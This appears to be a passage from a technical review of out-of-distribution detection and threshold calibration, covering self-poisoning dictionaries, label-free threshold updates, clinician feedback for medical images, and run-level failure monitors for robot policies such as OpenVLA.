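OOD inputs entering the ID bank did little harm on average, although they are the more obvious danger. The dictionary did much worse because it adds a fixed share of every batch, even when the batch contains only ID inputs. The ID inputs it adds raise the scores of similar ID inputs, which become the next candidates. In the end, more than 90% of the dictionary's entries were ID inputs. This happens most readily when OOD inputs are rare and come in bursts, since most batches then contain none.

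The theory follows one number, the share $\rho$ of stored entries that are wrong. If $q(\rho)$ is the expected share of wrong entries among the next additions, $\rho$ rises while $q(\rho)>\rho$ and falls while $q(\rho)<\rho$. In Balachandran's measurements, $q$ was almost exactly a straight line, $q(\rho)=a+b\rho$, where $a$ is the error rate of a clean dictionary and $b$ describes how strongly past errors cause new ones. The share of wrong entries then settles at

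$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b} \quad \text{if } a < 1-b,$$

and at 100% otherwise. The slope $b$ works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. With $a = 0.02$, a slope of 0.5 leads to 4% wrong entries and a slope of 0.9 to 20%. From 0.98 upwards, the whole dictionary becomes wrong.

The measured slopes lay between 0.93 and 0.96 in all 96 settings. With $a$ at about 0.05, this means the dictionary was completely or almost completely poisoned. Balachandran attributes the similar slopes to the rule of adding a fixed share per batch, not to the encoders. The theory also predicts the OOD share of the stream at which the dictionary becomes mostly wrong, and this prediction agreed with the experiments in every setting. But the test was lenient, with only four OOD shares and a tolerance of about a factor of three. The model also assumes that only the number of wrong entries matters, not where they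 are.

Balachandran's gated version breaks the loop by comparing each candidate with a frozen set of ID examples rather than the dictionary. Wrong entries therefore can't influence later additions, even if an attacker chooses the OOD inputs. In the main setup, only inputs with a p-value of about 0.006 or less can enter the dictionary. The share of wrong entries stayed at or below 11.1% in the main experiments.

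However, the gated dictionary didn't improve detection either, and adding thousands of correct examples to the ID bank changed AUROC by less than half a point. On these embeddings, an engineer could leave the reference set alone and update only the threshold with almost no loss in detection performance.

### Updating the threshold without labels

Balachandran's other method, CDC, sets the threshold from a window of recent unlabelled inputs. If a share $\pi$ of the stream is OOD, the detector can flag the top $\alpha(1-\pi)$ of all inputs without exceeding the target false-alarm rate $\alpha$. With a 10% target and 5% OOD inputs, it can flag the top 9.5%. Even if every flagged input were ID, the false-alarm rate would be $9.5/95$, or 10%.

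CDC estimates $\pi$ from the p-values of the new inputs against the old calibration set. Like DSDE, it counts the high p-values, since OOD inputs should have low ones. In a window of 4,000 inputs with no OOD inputs, about 2,000 p-values would exceed 0.5, so if only 1,900 do, the estimate is 5%. CDC then adds margins for sampling error, which reduce the share of inputs it flags, especially in small windows. At 95% confidence in this example, it would flag the top 6.9% of inputs with a window of 4,000, the top 4.2% with 1,000, and none with 200.

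The guarantee assumes that the window is an independent sample of the current stream and that CDC doesn't underestimate $\pi$. Upward drift raises CDC's estimate, because it lowers the p-values of ID inputs and CDC then counts some of them as OOD. OOD inputs with ordinary scores lower the estimate. The second assumption holds only if drift has the larger effect, and an engineer can't check this from unlabelled data. Fixing an upper limit for $\pi$ in advance avoids the assumption, but the detector will then miss more OOD inputs.

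Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 cases where the old threshold gave at least 12% false alarms. With CDC, the false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, even when OOD inputs came in bursts and violated the independence assumption. These cases were favourable to CDC, because selecting for excess false alarms also selects for upward drift. The median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set with labels achieved.

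Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the highest-scoring 10% of ID inputs used to lie above a certain score, and now 14.5% of the stream does. Perhaps ID scores have drifted upwards. Or perhaps nothing has drifted, and 5% of the stream now consists of OOD inputs that score exactly like the top tenth of ID inputs ($0.95 \times 10\% + 5\% = 14.5\%$). The unlabelled data are identical in both cases. A method that guarantees 10% false alarms in case of drift can flag only 10 of those 14.5 points, so it catches at most 69% of the OOD inputs if they are the real cause. In general, the limit is

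$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

At a 10% target, it is 92% when OOD inputs make up 1% of the stream and 53% when they make up 10%. This is a worst case, and OOD inputs that score above the ID tail are easier to catch.

### Asking people, and refitting at each site

Labels can distinguish drift from OOD inputs. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, designed a system that asks physicians about at most 5% of incoming medical images. It divides all scores so far into a low and a high group and asks about images just on the ID side of the boundary, because accepting an OOD image is the more dangerous error. The system stores the embeddings of reviewed images and uses them to adjust later scores:

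$$s'(x) = s(x) + 0.08\,\big(S_{\text{OOD}}(x) - S_{\text{ID}}(x) + H(x)\big).$$

$S_{\text{OOD}}$ is the image's highest cosine similarity to any reviewed OOD image, and $S_{\text{ID}}$ is its highest cosine similarity to any reviewed ID image. $H$ is 0 if both are below 0.8. Otherwise, $H$ is 1 if the closest match is OOD and −1 if it is ID.

Ye and colleagues added this to OODD, a detector with the kind of dictionary that Balachandran found prone to self-poisoning. The averages over four medical benchmarks were:

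| Feedback | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Random images reviewed, no $H$ term | 71.0% | 76.8% |
| The system's own guesses instead of reviews | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Random images reviewed, full formula | 62.5% | 81.4% |
| CHILD | 60.3% | 81.9% |

Real labels helped much more than the system's predictions. Most of the gain came from trusting close matches to reviewed images, while choosing which images to review improved FPR@95 by only 2.3 points. The experiments used the benchmarks' labels in place of physicians' reviews, so the simulated reviews contained no mistakes.

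CHILD improves the ranking but doesn't calibrate the threshold. Ye and colleagues report no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. The factor of 0.08 also depends on the detector's scale and would hardly change scores in the hundreds. The reviewed images come from near the boundary, so they can't serve directly as a new calibration set. Recalibration needs a random sample. If 90% of 2,000 images are ID, reviewing a random 5% of them would yield about 90 ID examples.

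A system used at many sites needs such a sample from each one, and again after each change of equipment, so people may be tempted to use small calibration sets. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable the resulting cut-points can be. It describes a system that decides how far a model that outlines the heart in MRI scans should adapt to each scan, using cut-points fitted on 20 labelled cases. Resampling those 20 cases changed the decision group for a median of 15.2% of the evaluation cases. This system is not an OOD detector, but an OOD threshold set from 20 ID cases is also unreliable. With a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 14%.

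### Unfamiliar inputs and failures

Even a perfectly calibrated threshold controls only how often the detector flags familiar inputs. It doesn't limit how often the model fails, because the model can fail on familiar inputs. It can also handle unfamiliar inputs correctly.

Robots provide clear examples because each run ends in success or failure. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 100 times in simulation under each condition:

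| Camera images | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57 | 43 |
| Partly covered by a black rectangle | 17 | 83 |
| Colours shifted | 100 | 0 |

A detector that flagged every altered image and no unchanged one would be perfect at OOD detection. As a failure detector, it would raise 117 false alarms in 200 runs and miss all 43 failures on unchanged images. (All runs used the same random seed, so the table isn't good evidence that shifting the colours helps.)

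Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, found the same gap between OOD detection and failure over a wider range of changes. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of 1,400 runs with altered inputs. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when objects were in new positions to 77.5% when the camera had moved. Their OOD classifier flagged 1,184 of the runs, of which 604 failed, and missed the other 45 failures. They therefore use a separate model to predict failure from the type of change, the robot's movements and OpenVLA's internal features. Its AUROC rose from 68.5% after 10 actions to 85.0% after 60.

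A monitor can also focus on the robot's behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor that detects impending failures from inconsistent actions and abnormal task progress.

*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes GLOVES, a system that uses conformal p-values to decide when to correct a robot's actions. GLOVES uses a generative model that produces expert movements from random noise. To score a proposed action sequence, it uses the model to map the sequence back towards that noise and takes the squared length of the result. It corrects the action if the score's p-value among expert examples is 0.005 or less.

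GLOVES flagged 0.3% of unaltered actions, within its 0.5% target for false alarms. It caught 76% of deliberately altered actions on average, but only 34% of those in which the robot repeated its previous movement. Sun and colleagues point out that a repeated movement can still suit the situation, so missing one doesn't necessarily mean missing a failure. Correcting only the flagged actions gave about the same task success as correcting all of them, with differences between −1.7 and +3.9 percentage points.

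### One threshold for a whole run

A robot's monitor checks the score many times in a run, and each check can raise a false alarm. If the checks were independent, 26% of runs with 100 checks would have at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.3% per check, and 99.4% would at a rate of 5%. Successive scores are usually similar, which lowers these percentages by an amount the engineer can't know in advance.

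Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from single time steps. Their monitor had an AUROC of 97.2% for recognising the steps shortly before a failure. On unchanged images, its warnings were active only 2.6% of the time, but it still started an average of 3.3 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since runs with unchanged images also fail. Zhu and colleagues counted only runs that later succeeded. After 60 actions, their predictor was flagging 12.5% of these runs, but 50.7% had triggered an alarm at some point.

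The remedy is to treat each run as one calibration example. The engineer records the highest score of every successful run and sets the threshold by the ranks of these maxima. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the chance of any false alarm during the run is at most $\alpha$, however the steps within a run depend on each other. This leaves fewer calibration examples, since 100 runs of 200 steps provide 100 examples rather than 20,000.

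A constant threshold works poorly if scores change during the task. Suppose they average 10 with a standard deviation of 4 while the robot grasps an object, and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 while it carries the object. A threshold high enough for grasping would miss a score of 6 during carrying, although that is six standard deviations above normal. A time-varying threshold avoids this. With $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ for the mean and standard deviation at step $t$, estimated from separate successful runs, the engineer computes

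$$M_i = \max_t \frac{s_i(t)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

for each calibration run, takes the conformal cut-off $c$ from these values, and raises an alarm when $s(t) > \mu_t + c\,\sigma_t$. With $c = 3$, the thresholds are 22 for grasping and 4.5 for carrying. For normal scores and a 5% target, $c$ would be 1.645 if a run's standardised score never changed, and 3.28 if 100 steps were independent. Calibrating on whole runs finds the right value without a model of the dependence.

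### Failure detectors in new settings and on new tasks

FAIL-Detect, the system in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), uses a time-varying threshold of this general form. It learns only from successful runs and treats failure as a kind of OOD input. Its best-performing score uses a model that maps ordinary observations to Gaussian noise, and the score is the squared length of the mapped vector. In this system, a false alarm means flagging a run that succeeds, even if its inputs are unfamiliar.

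In simulation, thresholds from the original setting still worked after the camera moved by 10 cm, but on real robots they often stopped working when the objects changed. When Xu and colleagues gave the robots a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or a towel in a new colour, most scores led to more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. They suggest that these runs were slower and jerkier than usual, so some perhaps deserved to count as failures. Their remedy is a separate threshold for each setting, based on successful runs there, but such runs are hard to collect where the robot usually fails.

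*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tests detectors on tasks that played no part in training or calibration. The system learns from successful and failed runs of several tasks, using the robot model's internal features, and sets a time-varying threshold on successful runs of the same tasks. Its competitors include distance scores that subtract an input's distance to failed runs from its distance to successful ones. The AUROCs, averaged over four simulated benchmarks, were:

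| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3% | 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 80.9% | 69.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| SAFE, simple network | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The distance scores nearly matched SAFE on seen tasks but dropped further on unseen ones. In one benchmark, the Mahalanobis score fell from 88.4% to 52.8%, barely better than chance. This happens partly because a new task looks unusual even when the robot performs it well. On a real robot, no method exceeded 64% on unseen tasks.

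Run length could have distorted some of these results. In one simulator, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. Gu and colleagues therefore compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

The thresholds transferred less reliably than the rankings. On unseen tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in two of five benchmarks, both simulated, and exceeded it in the other three, including the real-robot one. No competing score kept to its target in every benchmark where it was tested. Gu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the score distributions of seen and unseen tasks. Restoring a 5% guarantee for a new task would take at least 19 successful runs of that task.
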